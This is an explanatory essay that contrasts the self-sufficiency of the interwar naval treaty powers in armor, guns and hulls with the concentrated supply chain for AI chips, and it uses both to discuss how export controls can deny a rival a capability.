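# Why interwar naval powers could not deny one another armaments, and how AI chips differ

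## What does it take to deny a rival a weapon?

Between the two world wars, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships by treaty. None could have stopped another from building them by withholding supplies, because each made its own armor, heavy guns and hulls. By contrast, the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) come from a long supply chain with several steps that only one or a few firms can perform. Most of those firms are in the United States and countries friendly to it, and some of those governments have already used that position against China.

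In December 1941 Japan commissioned the *Yamato*, which with her sister ship was the largest battleship ever built. U.S. Naval Institute (1951) described her as entirely Japanese, including her guns and armor, and Stewart, in *Japanese Gunmountings*, traced all her guns and turrets to a single naval dockyard at Kure. No foreign supplier could have delayed her construction.

The Dutch government gave ASML, a Dutch company, a licence to sell a Chinese customer one $150 million machine for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. American officials lobbied against the sale from 2018 on, and the Dutch did not renew the licence after it expired unused on 30 June 2019, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. Press reports named the buyer as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.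 ASML is the only company that makes such machines, so the buyer could not get one elsewhere.

### The naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 bound the five states named above, the treaty powers. It was meant to prevent a building race like the one before the First World War. Its strictest limits were on capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships in each navy. Japan's cap was 60 percent of the British or American one, though its own analysis called for 70, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019). A new capital ship could only replace one that had served 20 years, and it could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 16 inches. The treaty also brought a long pause in battleship construction, known as the "building holiday". The treaty expired on 31 December 1936.

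The Washington treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 introduced limits for most of these ships. It also extended the pause in battleship building by five years and cut the British, American and Japanese battle fleets to 15, 15 and 9 ships. The three navies were allowed 15, 18 and 12 heavy cruisers, plus a fixed tonnage of light cruisers with guns no larger than 6.1 inches. France and Italy refused the cruiser terms. The London treaty expired on the same day as the Washington treaty, except for its rules on submarine warfare.

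The system of naval limits was failing by March 1936, when Britain, the United States and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty. Japan had walked out of the talks when the British and Americans would not change the tonnage ratio, and Italy did not sign. The three signatories dropped limits on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships. The new 14-inch maximum for battleship guns would go back to 16 inches unless all five Washington powers signed by April 1937. The signatories promised to tell one another what they were building, and "escalator" clauses let them exceed the limits if an outsider did so first. The treaty was to run until the end of 1942, but the outbreak of war in 1939 cut it short.

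All three agreements restricted ships. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that none of the period's arms treaties tried to stop the spread of the science and technology behind the weapons.

### Why AI needs chips in large numbers

AI's closest equivalent to tonnage is compute, the total amount of calculation a developer's chips can perform. A developer trains a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little each time. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and a leading model requires so much of it that a single chip would need centuries to do it. So developers link many thousands of AI chips, processors built for these calculations, and run them side by side for weeks or months. They then need more chips to run the finished model for users.

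Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months over the deep-learning era. At that rate, it grows fourfold each year and about a thousandfold in five years. Individual chips improve much more slowly, so developers have had to buy more of them.

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists large datasets, specialised labour and electricity as requirements for AI alongside compute. A foreign government cannot use export controls to restrict electricity that a rival generates at home, and it would struggle to restrict the rival's engineers. It can control exports of chips because they are physical goods that have to be shipped. Chips also age fast. Marciniak notes that newer and more efficient generations soon displace them, whereas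 under the Washington Treaty, a battleship was expected to last 20 years. A state that loses access to new chips still has its old ones, but it falls behind sooner than a navy would with old ships.

### Denial leverage and its neighbours

Denial leverage is the power to influence a rival by withholding, or threatening to withhold, something it needs and cannot soon get elsewhere. Once the supplier has cut off everything, it has nothing left to threaten to withhold and can influence the rival only by offering to resume sales.

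Denying a rival a weapon is different from outbuilding the rival. If Britain had answered each new Japanese battleship with two of its own, Japan would still have had the battleship. The escalator clauses of 1936 permitted this kind of response. Outbuilding can work very well for the richer side, but it changes the balance between the fleets without stopping the rival's yards from building.

General sanctions instead aim to hurt a country's economy until its government changes its mind. Such coercion is common. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) cites a dataset of 1,412 sanctions cases between 1945 and 2005, of which 845 involved imposed sanctions and 567 only threats. A boycott of a country's exports is also coercion, but it can leave the arms factories with every part they need. Sanctions succeed only if the government gives in, whereas a successful denial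 works even against a government willing to suffer, because its factories cannot make the weapon without the missing part.

Price matters surprisingly little here. Akimitsu explains that a small percentage rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product by that percentage times the input's share of total cost. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a metal makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip. A tenfold rise in the metal's price would make the chip only 0.9 percent more expensive, which would hardly matter to anyone, but the chip could not be made if the metal stopped arriving.

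Verification, or checking that a rival keeps its promises, does not by itself give a state the power to stop a violation. Japan, Italy and Germany all cheated extensively on the naval limits, according to Naval Gazing, for instance by building a nominally 10,000-ton ship that displaced about 12,000 tons. Even a perfect inspector could only have reported the excess. A supplier, by contrast, can deny a rival equipment without verification. The Dutch did not have to inspect a Chinese factory to withhold a machine from it. The supplier thus avoids a classic difficulty of arms control, which Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman: inspections that reassure one side about the other's compliance may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit.

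### What has to be true for a denial to work

First, there must be few suppliers. Economists measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with four sellers with equal shares scores 2,500. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. In Akimitsu's figures for July 2026, EUV machines score 10,000 and the cloud services that rent out computing power score 1,410.

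Denial, however, depends on how many governments control the suppliers. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI chip, but two are South Korean and the third is American. A government can also lack jurisdiction where one would expect it. At the time of the ASML sale, Washington could require a licence for many foreign products bound for China only if American components made up more than 25 percent of their value. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it did not meet this threshold. The United States therefore had to persuade the Dutch.

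The rival must also lack a ready substitute, such as another seller, another material or its own production. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) models world trade on roughly this idea. Power in the model depends on how easily buyers and sellers can find new partners after a sanction, and on how far inputs are complements, so that plenty of one does not make up for losing another.

A substitute material can ease a shortage, as Japanese armor steel shows. *Ballistic Tests and Metallurgical Examination of Japanese Heavy Armor Plate* (DeRocher and Meye, 1947) reports the results of firing shells at twelve captured plates for the US Navy. Japan had run short of nickel, so its steelmakers had replaced part of it with copper in some plates. Two of the plates were 3¼ inches thick and were tested with the same type of shell at the same angle. The plate with added copper resisted slightly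 faster shells than the one with more nickel. A comparison of one plate of each kind proves little, and both were worse than average American armor, but the plate with added copper was still usable.

The rival must also be slow to replace what it is denied, because denial usually works by delaying it. The best-documented attempt is CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reviews the results. The Pentagon official who had directed export controls estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because the Soviet economy was so bad at absorbing new technology that it might have lagged anyway.

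CoCom also struggled to keep its suppliers together. The Japanese firm Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg broke its rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery. American analysts caught on only in 1987, when they noticed that Soviet submarines already had much better propellers. One careless member can undermine the supplier bloc, the group of states that must all refuse to sell.

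How soon anyone notices a leak depends a lot on the object, so a denial can work well at one step of a supply chain and poorly at the next. ASML says that an EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs some 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so it would be hard to move or run one without the company knowing. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary nevertheless told ASML that one might be operating in China. The company flatly denied it, and no evidence has become public (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Finished chips are far easier to hide, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market has outgrown the system meant to contain it.

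Finally, the suppliers have to be willing to lose the sales. China bought 41 percent of the machines ASML sold in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, all of them older models than EUV. Withholding only the best machine has been cheap for ASML, which says that demand elsewhere makes up for lost Chinese sales, but a ban on all its machines would cost it more. The members of the bloc also have different interests. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the United States has more at stake than its partners in the security contest with China, while Europe and East Asia have more to lose in trade.

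### A measure of delay

A simple formula puts several of these conditions together. For each withheld input, let r be the number of months until a replacement is available and s the number of months that existing stock will last. The input holds the rival up for r − s months, or for no time at all if that number is negative. The delay from the whole cut-off is the largest of these values:

delay = max(0, r₁ − s₁, r₂ − s₂, r₃ − s₃, …)

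The rival can work on all its replacements at once and only has to wait for the slowest, so the delay is the largest value, not the sum. For machines, s is how long those already installed can keep running without foreign parts and service.

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| State | Withheld input | r (months) | s (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
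| Self-sufficient | Armor plate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Self-sufficient | Nickel | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Dependent | Lithography machines | 84 | 24 | 60 |
| Dependent | Light-sensitive chemicals | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Dependent | Chip design software | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The self-sufficient state loses no time. It imports nickel, but it has a year's stock and needs only ten months to find another source or change its alloy. The dependent state loses 60 months, all because of the machines. Starting work on its own machines two years before the cut-off would reduce the delay to 36 months, while doubling its stock of chemicals would not reduce it at all.

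Now suppose that one government leaves the bloc and its firms can deliver equivalent machines within nine months. The value for machines drops to zero, the chemicals become the slowest item, and the delay for the dependent state falls from 60 months to 12. The unity of the suppliers matters so much because a single defection can remove most of the delay.

The formula is crude. It treats a replacement as either available or not, but the first substitutes tend to be scarce and poor. It also treats r as fixed, although a cut-off gives the rival a strong reason to shorten it. Japan, for example, began building its own heavy warships after neutral European states stopped selling them to it in 1904. Finally, suppliers have to forecast r, which the rival will try to hide, and they may well get it wrong. For the interwar navies, historians can at least check r afterwards by looking at what the navies'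 mills, gun factories and shipyards could make.

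## Could each naval power build its own battleships?

Between 1932 and 1937, all five treaty powers laid down new battleships in their own yards, with heavy guns and nearly all the armor made at home, so r in the delay formula was close to zero for the parts that mattered most. However, Britain ran short of armor in the late 1930s and bought a good deal of it from Czechoslovakia, and most of the Japanese armor that the US Navy later tested was worse than American armor.

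### Armor, guns and hulls

Armor was the hardest part of a battleship for a country to improvise. Only navies wanted it, so no civilian industry maintained the skills to make it. The plate's face had to be hard enough to break up a shell, and the rest had to be tough enough not to crack under the blow. Hardness and toughness are difficult to combine in steel.

The US Navy's 1937 gunnery manual, reprinted in Smith's *Introduction to the Development of Warship Armour*, describes how heavy armour plate was made. Steelmakers melted pig iron with ore or scrap, alloyed it with about 4 percent nickel for toughness and 2 percent chromium for hardness, and poured an ingot. The ingot for the front plate of a three-gun turret weighed about 190 tons and measured about 21 by 12 by 3½ feet. They reheated the ingot, squeezed it under a hydraulic press to about a third of its thickness, and cut off the part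 where impurities had collected. Then they held the plate at a very high temperature with its face against charcoal or a similar material so that carbon soaked into the surface, which took 10 to 14 days for a large plate.

Workers then did more forging, heat treatment, rough machining and bending before they hardened the plate. Steel becomes very hard when it cools suddenly from above a critical temperature, but sudden cooling from below that temperature has little effect. So in the method that Krupp of Germany developed, workers buried the back of the plate in clay or loam and heated the exposed face fast, until the front 30 to 40 percent of the thickness had passed the critical temperature. They quickly removed the plate from the furnace and sprayed it with water, first on the hot side and a moment later on both sides to limit warping. This made the front very hard and left the rest tough.

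An ordinary steel mill could not make thick armor plate. During the Civil War the United States lacked the plant to make single thick iron plates, so it armored most of its ships with layers of thin ones, which gave less protection. The Soviet Union, which was outside the naval treaties, still could not make the thickest plate at the end of the 1930s.

A single thick steel tube would stretch or burst under the pressure of the burning powder in a heavy gun. Gunmakers therefore heated a second tube until it expanded, slid it over the first and let it shrink as it cooled, so that it squeezed the inner one. The gas had to overcome that squeeze before it could stretch the bore. To build the *Yamato*'s 18.1-inch guns, according to NavWeaps, the Japanese shrank a second tube over the rear half of the first, wound the pair in wire, shrank a layer of two more tubes over the whole length and added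 a jacket at the breech. They then forced another tube inside with hydraulic pressure, in three stages, and cut the rifling, the spiral grooves that spin the shell. The finished gun was 21 metres long and weighed about 165 tonnes.

The gun also wore out after 150 to 250 rounds. Because of how Japan had built it, replacing the worn lining meant boring out the whole inner tube, so making a new gun was more practical. Japan made 27 of these guns. A navy that bought its guns abroad would have needed the seller for every replacement.

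The turret was in some ways harder to build than the gun. The revolving part of each *Yamato* turret weighed about 2,500 tonnes, as much as a large destroyer, and held hoists, rammers and motors to lift and load shells of nearly a ton and a half. Postan's official history of British war production ranks gun mountings among the most difficult supply problems in naval construction. A yard usually had to install a battleship's last turret about twelve months before the ship was completed, and needed the guns and mountings some months before that. By early 1938 British deliveries of mountings were at least three months late, mainly because skilled workers were scarce, and the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, eventually had to reschedule its entire building programme around them.

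The capacity to build hulls and turbines was easier to maintain, because large passenger liners needed them too. According to Hornby's official history *Factories and Plant*, shipbuilders could live on merchant work, while makers of guns and ammunition had only their own government and exports, and nearly disappeared after 1918. Size could still be an obstacle. Vickers, one of the greatest arms firms in the world, had no yard that could build the 45,000-ton battlecruisers the Admiralty planned in 1920. Merchant work was also not always enough. *Warship Building on the Clyde* (Peebles, 1986) cites a historian's view that only naval orders kept the Scottish river's yards active in the later 1930s.

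Much of this knowledge had crossed borders before 1914, because the firms that owned it sold it. Schneider of France won an Italian trial at La Spezia in 1876 with a 22-inch steel plate that outperformed its iron rivals, and it introduced nickel steel in about 1889. The first American armor makers, Bethlehem and Carnegie, started under Schneider's patents. An American, H. A. Harvey, then invented a process for infusing the plate's face with carbon, and all armor makers soon adopted the improvements that Krupp made in about 1893. Vickers built the battlecruiser *Kongo* for Japan, which afterwards made Vickers's type of armor at home under licence, according to NavWeaps. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* recounts that English shipbuilders invested in a Japanese steel mill and that Sheffield's steelmakers had sales and licensing agreements across the globe.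 These deals gave customers the means to produce without the leading firms, and foreign workers would keep what they had learned even if a government cancelled a licence.

### Who made what

The table gives the main producers of each country's capital ships between the wars. It leaves out some smaller ones.

| Country | Armor | Heavy guns | Hulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Vickers, Armstrong, John Brown, Cammell Laird, Beardmore | Vickers-Armstrongs | Private yards on the Clyde, Tyne and Mersey |
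| United States | Bethlehem, Carnegie-Illinois, Midvale | Naval Gun Factory, Washington | Navy yards at New York and Philadelphia, several private yards |
| Japan | Kure naval arsenal | Kure naval arsenal | Navy yards at Kure and Yokosuka, Mitsubishi at Nagasaki |
| France | Schneider and other private steelmakers | Naval foundry at Ruelle | Brest navy yard, Penhoët at Saint-Nazaire |
| Italy | Terni | Ansaldo, Odero-Terni-Orlando | Ansaldo at Genoa, Cantieri Riuniti dell'Adriatico at Trieste |

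At the end of the First World War, Britain was making armor at a rate of 44,000 tons a year and had the capacity to make 60,000. Three of its five armor makers had their armor works in Sheffield. Beardmore's was in Glasgow, and Armstrong's was at Openshaw in Manchester. According to Grace's Guide, Armstrong's installed its armor works there after buying the site in 1897.

Britain's armor makers barely survived the years of peace after the First World War. In October 1921 the Admiralty ordered the armor for its four new battlecruisers. John Brown's share was 9,700 tons, which the firm hoped would keep its plant running for two years. The Admiralty suspended the work in November and cancelled it after the Washington Treaty. Cammell Laird dropped a £250,000 plan to modernize its armor department. Its chairman said in 1929 that the firm used to consider its armor shops empty when they handled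 less than 6,000 tons a year, and that they now handled perhaps a couple of hundred.

At first the government would not pay for idle plant. In July 1923 an MP asked whether unused armor and gun works would get a grant as national necessities, and the government said no, according to Hansard (1923), the record of parliamentary debates. The Admiralty changed course in 1925 and made an agreement with the armor makers. They would keep their plant and skilled staff ready to produce a minimum tonnage each year, and the Admiralty would order only from them as long as their price, quality and delivery were satisfactory. The two sides renewed the agreement every year into the 1930s.

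On 9 November 1926 Charles Ammon, a Labour MP, told the First Lord of the Admiralty, William Bridgeman, that one of Britain's five armor plants could make all the armor for the cruisers the country was allowed to build before 1931, when work on heavy ships might resume. He asked whether Bridgeman was getting the firms to keep their plants and technical staffs. Bridgeman replied that he had already taken the necessary steps (Hansard, 1926). Eight days later another member asked what inducement he had offered. Bridgeman said that each manufacturer had received a share of the orders, at prices that took into account the higher cost of producing small quantities (Hansard, 1926).

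So the Admiralty spread one plant's worth of work over five plants and paid extra to cover the inefficiency. It was reluctant to call this a subsidy. When an MP complained about the expense in March 1927, Bridgeman answered that the Admiralty was paying only for armor it had ordered (Hansard (1927)). Two years later the government said it had paid £89,997 for "maintenance of productive capacity" in the year to March 1929, spread over that year's armor orders (Hansard (1929)). The earlier payments had been larger. *Continuity and Change* puts the subsidies for 1925 at £86,000 each for Vickers and Armstrong, £49,078 for John Brown and £41,365 for Cammell Laird. The total, about £262,000, was roughly what Cammell Laird alone had planned to spend on modernising one department.

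The case for paying was that a closed armor shop would be very hard to reopen. In 1919 the navy's chief designer had warned that making armor took great skill from workmen as well as chemists and metallurgists, and that Britain would fall behind without some provision for it. The Admiralty made similar arrangements for armor-piercing shells, which only Hadfields and Firth, both of Sheffield, could still make in large sizes. From 1922 the two firms undertook to maintain their plant and keep their trained staff, and they split the navy's orders five to three.

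Britain's surviving armor industry was small. Mergers between 1927 and 1929 combined the steel interests of Vickers, Armstrong and Cammell Laird, which left three armor makers. Postan puts the country's capacity after the treaty at about 3,500 tons a year, just enough for the ships Britain built between 1925 and 1931. As rearmament approached, the Admiralty subsidized new plant for another 18,000 tons, and it paid for further extensions in 1936 and 1938. By mid-1938 Britain had enough plant to raise output to about 62,000 tons a year in wartime. The expansion was slow, however, and part of the first 18,000 tons of new capacity was still not in place at the end of 1937. Because some armor makers had stayed in business, Britain did not have to relearn the craft, but they could not produce enough armor for rearmament without this new plant.

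The United States had three armor makers and more large shipyards than its navy could use in peacetime. The Naval Gun Factory, a government works in the Washington Navy Yard, made the heavy guns. American mills had learned from Schneider and Krupp, but they also developed armor of their own. Bethlehem and later Midvale developed a face-hardened plate without the carbon-soaking step. It could stop shells at least as well as the usual kind, but it tended to shed fragments, and the companies gave it up after a few years.

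Japan was the last naval power to develop the industry and concentrated it the most. Half a century before the *Yamato*, the largest warship its yards had assembled was the 4,200-ton cruiser *Hashidate*, and most of its parts came from France. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, about 30 percent of the materials in the battlecruiser *Haruna*, finished in 1915, came from abroad. Meanwhile, Japan developed gun and armor works at Kure, and by 1920 the navy minister was boasting that all his new warships were entirely Japanese-built. His boast doesn't prove the claim, but the *Yamato* supports it for the years that followed.

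Japan built gun turrets at home for two decades before it produced a really new design. American investigators found after the Second World War that every large Japanese gun mounting before the *Yamato*'s had been practically identical to the British ones made for the *Kongo* before 1914. Because Japan could build these copies itself, they protected it against a cut-off of foreign supplies as well as new designs would have.

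France had pioneered steel armor, and Schneider was still in business. The navy yard at Brest built the *Dunkerque* and the *Richelieu*, and Penhoët at Saint-Nazaire built their sister ships. The guns came from the navy's own foundry at Ruelle.

Italy was the weakest industrial power of the five naval powers, but it still made every major part of a modern battleship. It had set up the Terni steelworks in the 1880s largely to stop buying armor abroad, and in the 1930s Terni supplied plate for the *Littorio* class. The ships' 15-inch guns came from Ansaldo and Odero-Terni-Orlando. Ansaldo also built the *Littorio* at Genoa, and the Trieste yard built the *Vittorio Veneto*.

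### How good was Japanese armor?

A country that makes its own armor may make it badly. The best evidence is the American firing tests on captured Japanese plates, the same tests that compared copper with nickel. The US Navy found the plates at Kure and a nearby proving ground, shipped eighteen to Dahlgren, Virginia, and fired at twelve in September and October 1946.

The testers stood each plate about 400 feet from the gun, wedged it at a chosen angle and piled sand behind it. They magnetised the shells and fired them through coils of wire, which recorded the speed. By varying the speed they could estimate the plate's ballistic limit, the lowest speed at which the shell would get through. DeRocher and Meye then gave each limit as a percentage of the speed that a standard formula predicts:

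V = (F × √e × d) ÷ (41.57 × √m × cos θ)

F = 6 × (e/d − 0.45) × (θ² + 2,000) + 40,000

Here V is the shell's speed in feet per second, m is its weight in pounds, d is its diameter in inches, and e is the thickness of the plate in inches. The angle θ, in degrees, is zero when the shell hits the plate square on.

The thickest plate was 26 inches, made for the front of a turret on the *Shinano*, the *Yamato*'s second sister ship. For a 2,700-pound, 16-inch shell hitting it square on, F is 54,100 and V is about 2,043 feet per second. A shell at 1,992 feet per second went through the plate, while another at 1,707 made a hole but did not pass through. The testers put the limit at about 90 percent of V, or 1,840 feet per second.

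The full results were as follows. "Uniform" plates have the same hardness all the way through.

| Plate | Japanese limit (% of V) | American average (% of V) |
|---|---|---|
| 7¼-inch, face-hardened | 118 | 112.8 |
| 13-inch, face-hardened | 87 | 89.7 |
| 15-inch, face-hardened | 82 | 89.6 |
| 26-inch, face-hardened | 90 | none made |
| 3-inch, uniform | 107 | 110.6 |
| 3¼-inch, uniform, with copper | 104–105 | 111.8 |
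| 3¼-inch, uniform | 101–102 | 111.8 |
| 6-inch, uniform | 98 | 107.2 |
| 6-inch, uniform | 98 | 107.2 |
| 7-inch, uniform | 94 | 105.4 |
| 9¾-inch, uniform | 94–95 | 96.3 |
| 12-inch, uniform | 91 | 95.1 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the formula is rough and fits some combinations of plate and shell better than others. The American average in the last row is for 13½-inch plate, the nearest thickness available.

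Ten of the twelve plates fell short of the American average. DeRocher and Meye found that the Japanese steel contained a lot of dirt and had little resistance to sudden shock, and that the face-hardened plates were neither hard enough nor hardened deeply enough. Some of these problems came from the manufacturing process, such as cooling the plates in oil, where American mills used a water spray.

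The 7¼-inch plate equalled the best American armor of its thickness, and the testers could not really explain why, since its steel was dirty too. Against a second type of shell, its lead shrank to almost nothing (110–111 against 109.7). NavWeaps identifies it as an experimental plate, probably based on German data Japan received during the war. In that case, it shows what Japanese steelmakers could do by the end of the war but is weak evidence about the armor fitted to Japan's warships. The other plates are not a random sample either, since they were whatever the Americans found at an arsenal and a test range.

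No American mill had ever made a 26-inch plate, so DeRocher and Meye had nothing to compare it with, but they expected American armor would have come closer to 100 percent. The plate was also brittle, and both shots broke it in half. In the turret, however, it would have leaned back at about 45 degrees, and they calculated that no modern American 16-inch shell could have penetrated it at that slope from any range. A hit might still have cracked it and put the turret out of action.

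Japan could make up for inferior armor by making it thicker. The widest gap in the table is for the 7-inch plate. By the same formula, an 8-inch plate of the Japanese steel would have matched the average American 7-inch plate. So even in the worst case, Japan needed only an extra inch, which would have made the plate about 14 percent heavier. That would have been a difficult trade under the Washington limit of 35,000 tons, because each added ton of armor left one ton less for the rest of the ship. But the *Yamato* was built after the limit had lapsed, and was nearly twice that size.

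A foreign supplier that refused to sell Japan better armor plate could therefore have made Japan's battleships heavier or somewhat more vulnerable, but could not have stopped Japan from building them.

### What they still bought abroad

None of the five powers was completely self-sufficient, even without counting raw materials and imported machine tools. Japan kept buying from Sheffield after its navy minister had declared it independent of foreign suppliers. Corker (2016), in *The Business and Technology of the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1900-1930*, lists orders that the Imperial Japanese Navy placed with Hadfields, the shell maker, between 1920 and 1930. Japan had its own shell industry, so it probably placed these orders more because it wanted the best available product than because it needed to buy abroad.

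France may have bought armor from British firms. *Steel Armour*, a 1928 article in the Auckland *Sun*, relayed a Berlin newspaper's report that British firms had agreed to supply armor plate for French warships, and French firms to supply light steel for British ones. German steelmakers were protesting because they thought the deal broke the rules of the steel cartel that they and the French belonged to. The account is third-hand and doesn't show that any armor was delivered. France was not building any battleships in 1928, so the plate would have been for smaller ships. If the story is right, the two industries seem to have been swapping orders because they were short of work, not because France could no longer make armor.

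Britain's purchase of armor from Czechoslovakia is much better documented. In 1935 the Admiralty expected its need for armor to rise from some 22,000 tons in 1936 to about 42,000 in 1939, and its new plant was running late. According to Postan, it therefore bought over 12,500 tons of Czech plate, about 30 percent of the expected need for 1939. By the outbreak of war 10,000 tons had arrived. Germany had occupied the Czech lands in March 1939 and so controlled the rest of the order.

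This dependence on Czech armor probably gave nobody much leverage to deny Britain battleships. By 1939, late gun mountings and shortages of the instruments that aimed the guns had slowed construction so much that the Admiralty could reduce its demand for armor, and British plants could by then produce far more than the reduced programme required. If the Czechs had refused to sell, Britain's new battleships would probably have been finished at about the same time, because their gun mountings were late anyway.

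## Did the naval powers depend on foreign minerals, fuel or machine tools?

The naval powers made their own armor, but most of them had to import the nickel for it. In 1929 Canada produced about 90 percent of the world's nickel, and nearly all the rest came from New Caledonia, a French colony in the Pacific. The United States produced about two-thirds of the world's oil. A few governments acting together could therefore have cut Japan and Italy off from nickel and oil that a modern navy needed, so the treaty powers seem to have had some leverage to deny one another armaments.

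For most of these materials, though, a battleship needed only small amounts or its builders could use substitutes. Oil was the big exception, but countries needed it to sail battleships rather than to build them.

### What each country had to import

Sir Thomas Holland's *The Mineral Sanction as an Aid to International Security* (1935) sets out what each great power mined and what it had to buy. Holland was a geologist who had headed India's munitions board. The table uses his figures for 1929, before the Depression cut output.

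| Input | Largest producer | Britain | United States | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Canada, 90% | Canada | Imports | Imports | New Caledonia | Imports |
| Chromium ore | Southern Rhodesia, 45% | Southern Africa, India | Imports | Home | New Caledonia | Imports |
| Iron ore | United States, 37% | Home, some from Spain | Home | Mostly imports | Home | Mostly imports |
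| Oil | United States, about 67% | Mostly imports | Home | Mostly imports | Imports | Imports |

A naval power could count on minerals from its empire only while the sea route stayed open. Holland listed France as short of nickel and chromium even though its colony New Caledonia mined both.

The Admiralty expected to need 42,000 tons of armor in 1939. At about 4 percent nickel, that armor would have contained about 1,700 tons of the metal, or 3 percent of the world's output in 1929. Guns, shells and machinery needed nickel too, but a country could store several years' supply for its battleships. Germany bought five times as much American nickel in 1914 as in any of the three years before, most of it in the first six months. A cut-off would also have had to stop nearly all shipments, because a few percent of world supply could have kept a large armor program going.

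Navies needed chromium for armor and armor-piercing shells. The British Empire mined about 64 percent of it, going by Holland's list of the main producers, but Japan mined enough for its own peacetime needs. Italy did not, though it could have tried to buy from Greece, Yugoslavia or Turkey, which all exported the ore and had not signed the naval treaties. Withholding chromium might have made Italian armor more expensive, but probably would not have stopped Italy from making it.

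German steelmakers introduced molybdenum as an alloying metal around the time of the First World War. The United States mined about ten times as much of it as Norway, the next producer on Holland's list for 1933. Ordinary armor contained no molybdenum, so a navy could do without it as long as it had nickel, though losing both metals would have been more serious.

Manganese was in some ways a better target than nickel, because makers of ordinary steel need it and none of the main steelmaking countries mined enough. But India, Russia, the Gold Coast and Brazil all exported it, so many suppliers would have had to act together to cut off a buyer. Steelmakers could also use low-grade ore. When the United States ran short of manganese during the First World War, it raised its output of low-grade ore from about 98,000 tons in 1914 to 1.17 million in 1918, and its mills changed their smelting methods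 to use it.

Iron was the only material battleships used in bulk, and Japan had very little of it. In 1929 it imported nearly 2 million tons of ore and mined only 175,000. It also bought pig iron, scrap steel and worn-out European merchant ships, some of them to melt down. But if the ore it mined was about half iron, as American and Spanish ore was, it would have yielded over 85,000 tons of metal a year, more than enough for one *Yamato*. Without foreign ore and scrap, Japan could still have built battleships, but only by giving up almost everything else it made from steel. A ban on scrap alone would have had less effect, since armor makers could melt their pig iron with ore instead of scrap.

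An oil cut-off would have left a navy with new ships that it could not use for long. France and Italy produced almost no oil, and the British Empire's wells could not meet even Britain's own needs. Japan had a few wells, some oil from Sakhalin and some shale in Manchuria, but these together fell far short of its peacetime consumption. Its navy prepared for supply problems by building two of the country's largest refineries and a big fuel research institute, according to the U.S. Naval Technical Mission to Japan's *Japanese Research and Development* (1948). But the refineries still needed crude oil, and the United States cut off Japan's supply in 1941. Japan's shipyards could keep working because the country had enough coal, and a fleet with full tanks could still start a war and hope to capture an oil field.

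Making optical glass, which navies needed for rangefinders and gunsights, required skill rather than scarce minerals. Before 1914 Britain bought most of its optical glass abroad, much of it from Germany, and had to expand its own production quickly when war came. Japan's main optical firm, Nippon Kogaku (now Nikon), was founded in 1917, hired German engineers in 1921 and later made the *Yamato*'s rangefinders. A ship with poor rangefinders can sail and fire but will hit much less often, so refusing to sell glass could have made a fleet less dangerous without making it smaller, though by the 1930s it was too late even for that.

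### Holland's mineral sanction

Holland first proposed withholding minerals from aggressors in 1929, and the South African statesman Jan Smuts named the idea the "mineral sanction". Holland wanted it to replace the penalty in Article XVI of the League of Nations' covenant, which told members to cut off all trade and finance with a state that went to war in breach of its promises. This would have hurt the members too, some of them badly, and Holland thought nobody would use it. He compared it to a law that hangs people for stealing sheep, under which no jury would convict. In February 1933 the League's Assembly unanimously condemned Japan's conquest of Manchuria, and the next day the Japanese army began a new offensive. The League set up a committee rather than applying Article XVI.

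His argument had three premises. First, modern forces depend on machines, so in wartime an industrial country needs five to twenty times its usual supply of minerals. Second, no country has all the minerals it needs, not even the United States. Third, nobody can manufacture a mineral, whereas chemists were already learning to make substitutes for organic materials such as rubber, so he left them off his list. He added that plenty of one mineral does not make up for the lack of another, just as a car is useless without a spark plug. The delay formula makes the same assumption.

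The refusal would have been simple to carry out. The League would list minerals and metals, and each parliament would give its government the power to stop exporting them. If the Assembly then unanimously named an aggressor, customs officers in every member country would refuse to clear ships carrying the listed goods there. This would require no blockade or fighting. Trade in food, clothing and medicine would continue, so the sanction would cost suppliers little and they might keep to it. The United States could take part without joining the League, which mattered a great deal because, by Holland's estimate, the Americans and the British Empire together controlled three-quarters of the world's mineral reserves.

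Holland thought that an embargo on finished arms was useless against a country with its own arms factories. Britain had just tried one, banning arms exports to both China and Japan on 28 February 1933 and lifting the ban two weeks later when no other country had followed. The ban could hurt only China, which wanted weapons and could not make them. During those two weeks, British ships could still take Japan the materials for making guns. Holland argued that if the other powers had withheld minerals instead, they would have paralysed Japan's war effort and its industry. He listed bauxite, lead, manganese, mica, nickel, oil, platinum, mercury and tin as materials that Japan could not do without.

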